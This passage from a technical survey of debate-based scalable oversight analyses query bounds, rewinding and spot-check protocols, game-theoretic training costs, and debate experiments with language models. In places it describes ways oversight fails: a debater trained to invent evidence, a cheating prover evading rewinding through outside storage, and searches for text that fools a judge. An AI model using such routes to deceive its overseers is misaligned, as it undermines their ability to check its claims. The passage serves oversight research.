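Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better as long as human judgment is a black box. The proof holds even if an honest Bob and the judge work together as a single checker and see the whole tree from the start. It assumes that each leaf holds a different question and that every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ. For any checker that asks m questions, there is then a second set of human answers that reverses the correct verdict but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. To be right 99 per cent of the time under both sets of answers, the checker has to ask at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions, which comes to 63 in the depth-3 example.

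In the proof, however the checker distributes its questions over the leaves, some sensitive block receives at most 1/ρ^d of them, and changing the answers in that block reverses the verdict. Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because the argument applies to each problem separately, using that problem's best decomposition. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log n.

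The lower bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, so it is a bound on total work, not on human time. Li and colleagues mention in a footnote that doubly-efficient debate could settle the same tree with one judge query if the debaters can work through all q^d leaves. A machine might manage 970,299 leaves, but a tree of depth 10 has about 10²⁰.

To beat the bound, a protocol would need to use some knowledge of how people arrive at their answers. Classical interactive proofs get their power this way, by using the code of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would help.

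### Training against a fixed procedure

If every true claim has an argument within the sensitivity limit, and Alice can answer all the sub-claims, then she wins every run by being honest, whatever Bob does. Bob's procedure has a guarantee against every possible Alice. Li and colleagues call both strategies dominant, and their result holds for each question separately rather than on average over questions. "Dominant" is slightly inaccurate for Bob, because in a single run he would do better to choose the false sub-claim, if he knew which it was, than to draw one at random. The difference hardly matters over enough runs, because the random draw then catches a lie almost every time.

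Bob's procedure requires no knowledge of the subject. It uses only the combining rule and Alice's answers, so an ordinary program could do his part, and the developer would have to train only Alice. (The calculation can be expensive for irregular combining rules, since 99 sub-claims have 2⁹⁹ subsets to consider. For a majority vote, symmetry gives the solution directly.)

However, the reward for honesty is small. At depth 3, an honest Alice wins every run, while one who always lies may win up to 63 out of 64. Treating 293 runs as one debate makes the difference obvious, but doing so for the 20,000 training debates in the earlier example would take 5.9 million judgments.

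Training can also reward exaggeration when the argument for the true answer is fragile. Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, and a person judges the chosen paper directly, so the depth is 1. An honest Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive. If she claims 66 papers, she passes the check and has a 50/66 chance, or 76 per cent, of winning the run. Her top-level answer is correct, but she has learned to invent evidence. More runs would catch the invention, but then she would lose whether or not she was honest, so training would not favour honesty on that question. Li and colleagues see the limit as a natural restriction on arguments from fuzzy human judgments, but it means that honesty is the best strategy only on questions whose true answers have robust arguments.

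### One prover and no opponent

The single-prover protocols that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026 require a related condition, which they call ε-robustness. The computation's result must stay the same when a share ε of the human answers is wrong, even if the wrong answers change which questions come later. Li and colleagues point out that an ε-robust combining rule has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. The two approaches still cover different problems, because the single-prover protocols need an explicit description of the whole computation at the start, whereas Alice can invent her sub-claims as the debate proceeds.

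In the protocol for robust computations that needs the fewest human judgments, the prover commits to a list of answers by sending a hash, a short fingerprint that fixes the list without revealing it. It also gives a cryptographic proof that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier then makes 2/ε spot checks, or 200 human judgments for ε = 0.01. The theorem allows a false claim to pass with probability up to one half, so a developer would have to repeat the procedure. This protocol is secure only against a prover that can't break the cryptography. Another protocol is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but its number of queries also grows with the number of layers of questions that depend on earlier answers.

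Chen and colleagues reduce the number of queries to one, without requiring the argument to be robust, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The verifier must then be able to query the polynomial at arbitrary points, including points that don't correspond to any real question. The method therefore doesn't carry over to human judges, because a person's judgments can't be extended to those points the way a database can.

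Unlike the usual prover in cryptography, an AI model runs on a machine that the verifier controls. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this control in place of cryptography. The verifier saves the model's state just after the model has worked out its list of answers, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. The model doesn't remember the earlier questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them, just as if it had written down the list in advance. The protocol needs about 1.8/ε human judgments to limit the chance of accepting a false claim to one third, or about 180 for ε = 0.01.

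Debate can be compared with Li and colleagues' protocol on the tree of 970,299 leaves. Suppose two thirds of the sub-claims agree with the outcome at every vote in the tree. Reversing the top answer then takes at least 17³ = 4,913 wrong leaves, so ε is about 0.5 per cent. Spot-checking leaves at random needs about 900 judgments to find an error with 99 per cent probability, compared with 293 for the debate. The single prover must also produce all 970,299 answers, while Alice states only 99 at each level, or 297 per run.

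Like Chen and colleagues, Guan and colleagues object that debate needs one truthful model. This objection is strong against protocols in which only a capable Bob can find the lie, but weaker against Li and colleagues' protocol, where a program can play Bob.

Guan and colleagues also tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that sees only six pixels of an image and is right 59.4 per cent of the time, and the computation took a majority vote over many of these partial views. The verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80 as the number of votes rose from 256 to 67 million, with a chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. For the largest votes, the prover took about 60 times as long as computing the result directly. The votes were not close, and the query counts imply an ε of about 0.3. At ε = 0.01, the same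 level of certainty would take about 2,800 queries. No person answered any of the queries, and no model was trained against the protocol.

Rewinding also has to erase everything the prover could have learned since the saved state. Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if a cheating prover can access outside storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent with a file system or an internet connection might well have such storage.

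## Learning to debate from wins and losses alone

In Li and colleagues' protocol, a program can play Bob, so a developer only has to train Alice. Most debate protocols need two trained debaters, and neither starts with a good strategy. Game theorists have studied how many games two such players need to get close to an equilibrium if they learn only from the results. Their theorems cover a broad family of games that includes poker. For the four-message debate with ten possible messages per turn, the best of them gives a figure of about 1.1 million judged debates on a single question, ignoring constant factors.

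### Debate as a tree of moves

An extensive-form game is a game written as a tree of moves. In a debate, each branching point is an unfinished transcript, each branch is a possible next message, and each leaf is a finished transcript on which the judge gives a verdict.

An information set is a group of positions that a player can't tell apart when it is her turn. In poker, positions that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards belong to the same information set. In the four-message debate, both sides read every message, so each information set contains one position. Alice has 101 information sets and Bob has 1,010. If both debaters had to send their first messages at the same time, Bob wouldn't know which of the ten openings Alice had chosen. His ten first positions would merge into one information set, and he would have 1,001 in total.

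Perfect recall means players never forget what they have seen or done. A language model has it as long as the whole transcript fits into its input.

Under bandit feedback, a player sees only the path the game took and its result. The term comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. If Alice loses a debate, she doesn't find out whether a different follow-up would have won. Meng and Gao (2022), in *Generalized Bandit Regret Minimizer Framework in Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Game*, contrast this with full feedback, which requires a pass through the entire game tree.

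### A million debates for one question

Bai and colleagues proved that two players who learn from bandit feedback can find an ε-equilibrium, with probability at least 1 − δ, in

T = C × H³ × (XA + YB) × log(3H(XA + YB)/δ) / ε²

games. X and Y are the two players' numbers of information sets, A and B are the numbers of moves they can choose from at each, H is the length of the game in steps, and C is a constant that the theorem leaves open. In this theorem, ε limits the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating.

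For the four-message debate, XA is 101 × 10 = 1,010 and YB is 1,010 × 10 = 10,100, for a total of 11,110. With ε = 0.1, dividing by ε² gives 1,111,000 debates. At two minutes per verdict, people would spend about 37,000 hours judging them, or more than 18 years of full-time work. This total must also be multiplied by H³ and the logarithm. H³ is 8 if only a debater's own two turns count as steps, or 64 if all four messages count. The logarithm is about 16 for δ = 0.01. Using 8 for H³, the guarantee requires roughly 140 million debates before C is included.

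Filling in the whole table of transcripts took only 10,000 verdicts, about a hundredth of the 1.1 million. The extra verdicts deal with noise, since the theorem allows random results, such as those from a judge who rules for Alice on a given transcript only 60 per cent of the time. When both sides see everything, XA + YB is close to the number of possible transcripts. With 1/ε² equal to 100, the bound then amounts to judging each transcript about a hundred times. The theorem is much more useful for games like poker, where one information set can represent many hidden states.

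Bai and colleagues also show that no algorithm can succeed on every game with fewer than a constant times (XA + YB)/ε² plays, so their own result is the best possible, apart from the powers of H and the logarithm. In their hard case, only one player has real choices, and one sequence of moves is slightly better than all the others, which offer no clue to which one it is. Human judges are more predictable, since an argument that convinces someone in one wording usually convinces them in another. A learner that uses such similarities could need far fewer verdicts.

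Learning a game can also take fewer rounds when the best move is clearly better than the others. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, study small games with noisy results in which both players move once, at the same time, and one of them has only two options. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows as 1/ε². But if each player has a single best move, the number depends mainly on how much worse the other moves are. Suppose Alice's honest opening wins 90 per cent of debates and every other opening wins 50 per cent. The number of trials she needs to tell them apart is proportional to 1/0.4², or about 6, whereas the worst case grows as 1/ε², which is 10,000 if ε is 0.01. A debate with a visible transcript always has an equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomise, so training could take far fewer judgments if the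 judge clearly prefers honest arguments. Maiti and colleagues leave larger tables to future work, and their results don't cover trees.

### Balanced exploration

A player who explores by picking moves uniformly at random learns little about the large branches of an uneven tree. Suppose one of Alice's two openings leads her to a single later position, while the other leads to any of 99, depending on Bob's reply. If she picks each opening half the time and Bob replies at random, then in 10,000 debates she reaches the single position about 5,000 times and each of the others about 50 times.

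The balanced exploration policy of Bai and colleagues chooses each message with a probability proportional to the number of later positions that message can lead to. Alice then picks the second opening 99 per cent of the time and sees every position about 100 times. Each level of the tree has its own such policy, which chooses uniformly from that level on.

Balanced Online Mirror Descent, one of the paper's two algorithms, uses these policies only in its calculations, and the players never follow them. For Alice it works as follows.

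1. At every position, she starts with equal probabilities for all ten messages.
2. She plays one debate with her current probabilities and records the positions, her messages and the verdict.
3. A win counts as a loss of 0 and a defeat as a loss of 1. The algorithm divides this loss by the probability that she would choose these two messages, plus a small number γ times the same probability under the balanced policy. Messages she didn't send get a loss of 0.
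4. The algorithm then looks for new probabilities that have a low estimated loss but stay close to the old ones. When it measures closeness, it gives each choice a weight of 1 divided by its probability under the balanced policy.
5. Bob does the same for his side. After T debates, the algorithm returns each player's average strategy.

The division in step 3 makes up for how rarely Alice tries a particular pair of messages. At the start each pair has a probability of 1/100, so without γ a defeat would count as 100. That estimate is right on average, but it becomes very large when the probability is tiny. The γ term limits the estimate and makes it slightly too low. For a run of 1.1 million debates with H = 2 and δ = 0.01, the paper's formula sets γ to about 0.08, so the first defeat counts as 93. A defeat for a pair whose probability had fallen to 1 in 10,000 would count as about 1,100 instead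 of 10,000. The weights in step 4 keep these large estimates from causing large jumps in the probabilities. After the first defeat, the probability of Alice's last message at that position falls by only a little over 1 per cent of its value.

Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games with Perfect Recall*, had already used the division and a similar correction, without the balancing. Their number of games grows with X²A + Y²B, which comes to 1.03 billion for the four-message debate at ε = 0.1, more than 900 times the newer figure. (All branches of this debate are the same size, so the balanced policy is simply a uniform choice. The improvement comes from the weights, which treat second messages differently from openings.)

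Balanced Online Mirror Descent needs the shape of the tree before the first game. Bai and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because one pass through the tree reveals its shape, but nobody can go through every argument that can be written in English. *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2022) removes the requirement with Adaptive FTRL, which estimates the balance from the games already played. It needs only a factor of H more games than Balanced FTRL, the paper's algorithm that is given the tree in advance. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

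| Algorithm | Must know the tree | Games needed | Four-message debate (ε = 0.1, H = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXOMD (Kozuno and colleagues) | no | H²(X²A + Y²B)/ε² | 4.1 billion |
| Balanced Online Mirror Descent (Bai and colleagues) | yes | H³(XA + YB)/ε² | 8.9 million |
| Balanced FTRL (Fiegel and colleagues) | yes | H(XA + YB)/ε² | 2.2 million |
| Adaptive FTRL (Fiegel and colleagues) | no | H²(XA + YB)/ε² | 4.4 million |

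In the 2022 paper's experiments, all four algorithms performed about equally well. The large differences between the bounds therefore reflect what theorists can prove more than how the algorithms behave, at least on the games tested.

### Longer messages

With m possible messages per turn, XA + YB equals m⁴ + m³ + m² + m. Suppose the debaters have a vocabulary of ten words. One-word messages require the 1.1 million debates above. Two-word messages raise m to 100 and the number of debates to 10 billion, and three-word messages raise them to 1,000 and 100 trillion. Each word added to the message length multiplies the number of debates by about 10,000, because each of the four messages has ten times as many versions. Adding a turn for each side increases the number less, since six one-word messages require about 111 million debates. Algorithms that never list all the moves can avoid this growth,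 but they need further assumptions.

Training on more questions also takes more debates. A developer could treat a thousand questions as one large game that begins by drawing a question at random. That game has a thousand times as many information sets as the game for one question, and learning it takes about 1.1 billion debates. These algorithms keep separate probabilities for every position and carry nothing over from one question to the next, whereas a neural network might apply what it learned on one question to others.

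### What a small gap guarantees

Suppose the correct answer is yes and the judge is good enough for Alice to win with perfect play. Then, in a 0.1-equilibrium, Alice wins at least 90 per cent of debates against any Bob. The theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob plays well. He loses to a perfect Alice whatever he does, so any strategy he uses, even producing nonsense, is compatible with equilibrium.

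The theorem also does not show that the learned strategies are honest. That requires a separate proof that the equilibria of the debate protocol are honest. With a judge that favours length, like the one in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the equilibrium is to write long messages. If the judge decides by tossing a coin, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, so the debaters need no training to reach one.

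Such proofs can require far more accuracy than ε = 0.1. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, the players had to be within 0.000005 of their best payoffs. At that ε, even a game as small as the four-message debate would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ plays, if the same formula applied.

### The average strategy and the last one

Averaging is necessary because the strategies in a training run may never converge. In rock-paper-scissors, Alice might drift towards rock, then Bob towards paper, then Alice towards scissors. Each of these strategies is easy to beat, but the average over the run is close to the equilibrium.

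An average strategy over a tree must weight each version by how often it reaches a position. Suppose Alice's own choices lead her to a position with probability 0.9 during half of the run, and she always raises the passport problem there. During the other half, they lead her there with probability 0.1, and she never raises it. By the formula that Kozuno and colleagues give, the average strategy raises the problem at that position 90 per cent of the time, not 50.

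There is no obvious way to calculate such an average for neural networks. A developer can get the same effect by saving the versions from the run and drawing one at random for each debate. This may be acceptable for an experiment, but it is awkward for a product, which would switch between good and bad versions from one conversation to the next.

Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms with last-iterate convergence, meaning that the strategies the players are currently using approach an equilibrium. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that when players can't see each other's moves, this takes more games than making their average strategies approach one. After t games, the gap of the average strategies can shrink in proportion to t^(−1/2), but the gap of the last ones shrinks no faster than t^(−1/4). The number of games needed to reach a gap of ε therefore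 grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁴ for the last strategies, compared with 1/ε² for the average. At ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 games instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

The proof uses a game with two moves per player. Bob's best strategy is to choose each move half the time. While he does so, each of Alice's moves wins half the time, so she can't learn which mixture of the two would protect her if he changed strategy. Last-iterate convergence requires Bob to play well, which slows Alice's learning.

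Debaters read each other's messages, and *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that seeing the opponent's moves is enough to restore the faster rate. Its algorithm estimates the whole table of results and changes its strategy only about log t times in t games, which would suit a developer who collects verdicts in large batches. The proof was still difficult because someone has to play an exploiting move to find out whether it works, and that move may itself be a poor one. The result covers only games in which each player moves once. The four-message debate can be written in that form if Alice chooses a complete plan in advance, but she has 10¹¹ plans to choose from.

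*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives a last-iterate guarantee for trees at the slower rate. It bounds the gap by 2Kτ × log((t + T₀)/δ) × (t + T₀)^(−1/4), where K is the total number of moves over both players' information sets (11,110 in the four-message debate), and τ and T₀ are settings of the algorithm. Even with τ and the logarithm set to 1, the bound drops below 0.1 only after about 2 × 10²¹ debates, though Fiegel and colleagues conjecture that the constants would be reasonable in practice. Each update also has to recalculate the whole tree, which makes the method impractical for anything like real sentences.

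### Policy gradients and self-play

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which change a model's parameters so that moves followed by a high reward become more likely. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared generic policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, a common choice for language models, with algorithms specialised for games with hidden information. In over 7,000 training runs on five games, including Liar's Dice and two versions of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, the specialised algorithms did not beat the generic methods. Many researchers had believed that such games needed specialised algorithms because simple policy-gradient methods can cycle between strategies without settling on one.

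One of the generic methods, magnetic mirror descent, updates a strategy by choosing the π that maximises

expected reward − α × distance from π to ρ − (1/η) × distance from π to the current strategy,

where ρ is a fixed reference strategy, for instance a uniform choice among all moves. The last term keeps each update small. The middle term keeps the player from committing fully to one move, which dampens the cycling. PPO has counterparts of all three terms. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that it did poorly in earlier comparisons because researchers had tuned it badly, for example with too little of the randomness that the middle term encourages.

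The theory behind these methods does not quite match how developers use them. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) states that regularised policy gradients converge to an equilibrium when either the reference strategy slowly follows the learned one or the weight of the middle term falls over time. These results apply to strategies in normal form (probabilities over complete plans) or sequence form (probabilities of whole sequences of moves). A language model instead has a behavioural strategy, which gives probabilities for the next words after a particular transcript. The methods do surprisingly well with behavioural strategies in large games such as Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, but convergence is not guaranteed.

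*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists further successes of self-play, including a win over the world champions at the video game Dota 2 and vastly superhuman play at Stratego. These games have far too many positions for a bound based on listing them all, so the successes are good evidence that neural networks can generalize from one position to another. But a computer can score these games using almost no resources, which let the AI developers run enormous numbers of them, while every debate result requires a verdict.

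Checking how well debate training has worked is also harder. Rudolph and colleagues could calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would gain against each trained player, in under two minutes, because their games have only millions of information sets. For a debater that writes sentences, the best available test is to freeze it and train a new opponent against it. If the new opponent wins more often than the old one, the difference is a lower limit on what a perfect opponent would gain. If it doesn't, the frozen debater may be close to equilibrium, or the new opponent may have failed to find the winning arguments. The test also requires another round of judged debates.

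## Debating with whole sentences as moves

The bounds for game trees are useless when the moves are real sentences, because they grow with the number of possible messages. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead assume that an AI model can find the best reply to everything its opponent has written so far. Under a version of that assumption, two players who choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts need about 69,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. But each round uses far more information than one verdict provides.

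### One text per player

This model represents a debate as a table of scores. Alice and Bob each pick one of N texts at the same time, and the entry A(i, j) is Alice's score when she picks text i and Bob picks text j. In a zero-sum debate, Bob scores 1 − A(i, j). They play this game repeatedly. In *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, a talk about this work, Hazan (2023) estimated that there are perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, and said this may be too low. At five bits per letter, texts of only 200 letters already give that many strategies.

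An older method, multiplicative weights, gives every text a weight and picks texts in proportion to their weights. After each round, it raises the weights of the texts that would have done well. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, point out that its regret depends on the number of texts, N, only through log N, but its computing time grows in proportion to N. The obstacle is therefore computing time rather than the number of rounds, since no computer can update 2¹⁰⁰⁰ weights.

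### Why a perfect reply is not enough

An optimization oracle is a black box that searches the table for the player. The pure version takes the texts j₁, …, j_t that Bob has played and returns

the text i that maximises A(i, j₁) + … + A(i, j_t).

Alice could play whatever text the oracle returns, but Bob can exploit this. Suppose she has two texts, one about the passport and one about the price of flights, and for each of them Bob has a text that beats it but loses to the other. Alice starts with the passport text and loses. The price text would have won, so it leads 1–0 in hindsight and the oracle returns it. Bob beats it, but the passport text would have won this round, so the score is now 1–1. The oracle breaks the tie in favour of the passport text, and the cycle repeats. After 100 rounds Alice has lost 100 times, although playing either text every round would have won 50 times against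 the same texts from Bob. Her regret is 50.

Alice could choose between two texts by tossing a coin, but with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts she would have to spread her choices over a set she can't list. Hazan and Koren prove that a pure oracle doesn't solve this problem in general. Even if every call takes constant time, no algorithm can guarantee an average regret below 1/2 in less than about √N total time, where N is the number of texts. For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, √N is about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. They prove a similar limit for two players who each have such an oracle and want to estimate the game's value to within 1/4.

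Chen and colleagues summarise this result as an unavoidable regret of order √N. The theorem itself gives a lower bound on running time, but the two statements agree for an algorithm that spends constant time on each round. After about √N rounds, its average regret may still be 1/2, for a total of about √N/2. The bound comes from opponents who play misleading sequences. Hazan and Koren note that the same oracle would let Alice learn from about log N examples if Bob's texts came at random from a fixed distribution.

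### Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader

A smooth oracle adds a random number to the total score of every text before it picks the text with the highest score. With this oracle, Alice can use Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, an algorithm that Kalai and Vempala published in 2005.

1. She fixes the number of rounds T and sets η = √(ln N / T).
2. For every text i, the oracle draws a random number rᵢ from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η.
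3. In the first round, she plays the text with the largest rᵢ.
4. In every later round, she plays the text with the largest sum of rᵢ and its total score against Bob's texts so far.

One more round changes any total by at most 1, so if the random numbers are large, the leading text rarely changes and Bob gains little from reacting to the last round, at most about ηT over the whole run. But the largest of N draws is about (ln N)/η, and Alice may stick with a bad text until it has fallen that far behind. The sum ηT + (ln N)/η is smallest at the η in step 1, where both terms equal √(T ln N), so her regret is of order √(T ln N).

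For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ln N is 693. The average regret √(693/T) falls to 0.1 at T = 69,300, which gives the figure of about 69,000 rounds. At that point η is 0.1, so a typical random number is worth ten wins and the largest is worth about 6,900. Counting both terms of the sum would quadruple the number of rounds needed. Doubling the length of the texts would only double the number needed.

The algorithm as listed draws its random numbers once, which is safe if Bob's texts don't depend on Alice's. If Bob reacts to her texts, he could work out the numbers, so in self-play she needs new ones every round. With new numbers every round, a lead of one win hardly affects her choice in the example with two texts, and she wins about half the time.

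Chen and colleagues also use random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, which make the probability of playing text i proportional to e^(η × its total score). This is the multiplicative-weights rule, except that the oracle's random draw replaces the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ weights. Language models use the same kind of formula to choose their next word, so a model that samples its words is a natural candidate for a smooth oracle. But its probabilities for whole texts would have to fit this formula, using the texts' total scores against Bob, and nobody has shown that they do.

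### From two regrets to an equilibrium

Suppose both players use this algorithm, each has an average regret of 0.1 after 69,300 rounds, and Alice has won 60 per cent of them. Then no single text would have won Alice more than 70 per cent of the rounds against the texts Bob played, and no single text of Bob's would have held her below 50 per cent against the texts she played. If each player now draws at random from the texts they played, neither can gain more than 20 percentage points by changing strategy alone. Lowering this limit to 10 points requires each player to have an average regret of 0.05, which takes about 277,000 rounds. The average strategy is easier to store here than with neural networks, because it is a list of the texts a player used.

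The main new result in the 2023 paper concerns a stricter measure, internal regret, which is how much a player would have gained by replacing one particular text with another every time she played it. The algorithm for it calls the oracle about T ln(T/δ) times per round, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With T = 69,300 and δ = 0.01, that is about 1.1 million calls per round, compared with one for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader. Chen and colleagues note that zero-sum debates don't require the stricter measure.

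### Debates with replies

The table can represent a debate in which the players reply to each other, instead of submitting their texts at the same time, if each row and column is a complete plan for the debate. In the four-message debate, Alice has 10¹¹ plans. Each of Bob's plans needs a reply to each of her ten openings and a last message for each of the 100 combinations of her opening and follow-up, so he has 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰⁰ = 10¹¹⁰ plans. The natural logarithm of this number is 253, so Bob needs about 25,000 rounds to reach an average regret of 0.1, and Alice needs about 2,500. Learning from verdicts alone took 1.1 million debates.

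| Messages per turn | Bob's plans | Rounds with a smooth oracle | Debates with verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹¹⁰ | 25,000 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 10²⁰'²⁰⁰ | 4.7 million | 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 10³'⁰⁰³'⁰⁰⁰ | 690 million | 100 trillion |

With a vocabulary of ten words, each row makes messages one word longer and multiplies the number of rounds by at least 150. A plan has to cover every message the opponent might send, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to text length only if the debaters don't reply to each other.

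### Where the judgments went

The oracle needs the verdict the judge would give on each of N texts to return the best one. In the four-message debate that means 10,000 verdicts, if the judge is consistent. But a computer with all of these verdicts can find perfect play by working backwards from the last message, so the 25,000 rounds are unnecessary.

For real text, a developer could approximate the oracle by trying a limited number of replies. The forum post *debate with self play best of n optimization* describes sampling several solutions to a question and several critiques of each solution, then asking the judge about every pair. Sixteen solutions with sixteen critiques each would take 256 verdicts per question. In the repeated game, if each player kept 1,000 candidate texts and scored them all against every new text from the opponent, each round would take 2,000 verdicts, or 139 million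 over 69,300 rounds. The guarantee would cover only those candidates.

Alternatively, a model judge can give the verdicts, so the oracle calls use only computation. But a strong oracle makes the judge's errors more harmful, since an exact search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts would find any text that fools the judge.

Chen and colleagues say that, unlike doubly-efficient debate, their method doesn't require access to additional ground-truth judgments. This is true of the players' steps, but the entries of the table are themselves judgments that someone has to supply. Lechner and colleagues object that debaters in this model never have to learn how the judge decides. One reply is that a pretrained language model can already predict fairly well what convinces people, and can write a strong answer without trying many others. That may well be true, but then the model learned much of what the rounds were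 supposed to teach it during pretraining, which the theory doesn't count. In his talk, Hazan called the algorithm "not yet practical".

### Noise in debates between language models

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise improves debates between language models. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the passage, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. After each of up to five rounds, the judge either asked for more or voted, and gave the probability that each side was right.

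In the control condition, all three models always chose their most likely next word. A second condition added random noise (standard deviation 0.2) to the probabilities that each debater saw. In a third, the debaters sampled their words at a temperature of 0.8, which makes less likely words possible. A fourth combined the two kinds of noise. The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three noisy conditions than in the control, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the combination (p = 0.045, one-sided). The combination also reduced the number of debates without an answer (p = 0.035). Chen and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give the numbers.

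This is weak evidence. If the threshold is corrected for comparing three conditions with the control, p has to be below about 0.017. A judgment of exactly 50–50 counted as no answer, and the control judge often gave probabilities close to that, so some of the improvement may come from breaking ties. The paper prints one debate from each condition, all on the same question. The judge chose debater A in all four, although A defended one answer in two of them and the other answer in the other two. A judge biased towards the label "A" would produce this pattern, but one question isn't enough to establish that bias.

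The experiment also didn't test the theorem, because the models' weights never changed and a debate lasted at most five rounds, too few for a bound that needs tens of thousands. The models are old, too. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on code and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's labels in three pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 as its judge, and made almost no difference in the other two. Noise might affect newer models like these quite differently.

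### A small set of good texts

Most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts are gibberish, so a learner might do better by first finding the few worth playing. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) study tables in which Alice has an unknown set R of r good texts. Scores run from 0 to 2. Every text in R scores at least 1 whatever Bob plays, and every other text scores at most ρ, a constant below 1.

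The simpler of the two algorithms starts a list with one arbitrary text. For each text on the list, it repeatedly queries the oracle for the best reply to the rounds in which Alice played that text, and adds the reply to the list. Every member of R outscores every text outside R, so the best reply is always in R and only the starting text can be outside it. Whenever the list grows, Alice restarts an ordinary learning algorithm that chooses only among the texts on the list.

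Buzaglo and colleagues bound her swap regret by a constant times √(T r³ log r), which does not contain N. Swap regret is how much more she would have scored under the best fixed rule for replacing each text with another, and it is never smaller than ordinary regret. Their second algorithm also keeps ordinary regret at √(T log N) if no such set exists.

The proof seems to have a gap, because the algorithm searches for new texts only in the first log T rounds, about a dozen in a run of 230,000. If Bob later changed his texts so that the best reply was a member of R missing from the list, Alice could fall further behind in every round. Continuing the search throughout the run should fix this when a hidden set exists.

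For zero-sum debates, the new bound is useful only when r is tiny, because it grows with r³. At an average regret of 0.1, the bound is about 230,000 rounds for ten good texts, more than the 69,000 that Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader needs for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts. With that many texts, the new bound is lower only for r up to 7. Real arguments have many more versions than that. If ten words in an argument each have one synonym, the argument has 1,024 versions, and the bound rises to about 740 billion rounds.

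Honest arguments are also unlikely to form such a set. Even the clumsiest honest text would have to score higher than the most polished lie, whatever Bob wrote. A judge who scored texts this way could tell honest from dishonest ones by reading Alice alone, so Bob would be unnecessary. If the judge only declares a winner, the definition is stricter, since every text in R must beat every possible reply and every text outside R must lose to every reply. Alice then needs only one text from R, and the oracle returns one after a single round.

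Buzaglo and colleagues' own example of R, the set of grammatically correct sentences, is more plausible. But this set is enormous and includes well-written lies, and pretrained language models rarely write ungrammatical sentences anyway. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be too restrictive in some settings and suggest letting the good set depend on the opponent's move. This would suit debate better, because whether the passport objection works depends on whether Bob mentions the expedited passport.

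## Learning what the judge accepts while debating

Lechner and colleagues drop the best-reply oracle. Their debaters get one verdict per question and have to infer from these verdicts how the judge decides and which answers are right.

Lechner and colleagues put learning first because they doubt that an AI's main advantage over people is computing power. Even a superhuman AI runs on a physical computer, so it probably can't solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. They think that when an AI seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein shapes, it has learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

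### One verdict per question

Each round of their protocol has five steps.

1. A question arrives. The theory makes no assumption about where it comes from, so an adversary may pick it.
2. Alice answers yes or no.
3. Alice and Bob take turns giving n arguments each, all from a finite list.
4. The judge reads the arguments and declares yes or no. Alice wins if this matches her answer.
5. The debaters see the verdict. They never see the true answer.

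The judge always gives the same verdict on the same transcript. Every question must have exactly one answer that Alice can secure whatever Bob argues, and that answer is defined as the true one. The verdict can still be wrong if Alice argues badly, so the debaters can't just copy it.

Lechner and colleagues call the judge a verifier. A verifier class is the set of judges that the debaters consider possible. The debaters know the class but not which judge they face. The setting is realizable if one judge in the class gives every verdict. A mistake is a round in which Alice's answer is false, whether or not she wins the debate.

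One of the paper's classes of judges amounts to searching a contract. In every round, the debaters argue over whether a four-clause contract, which they have not read, lets the tenant sublet. An argument points to a clause, and the judge says yes if either debater has pointed to a clause that permits subletting. At most one clause does, so the class contains five judges, one for each clause that might give permission and one for a contract in which none does.

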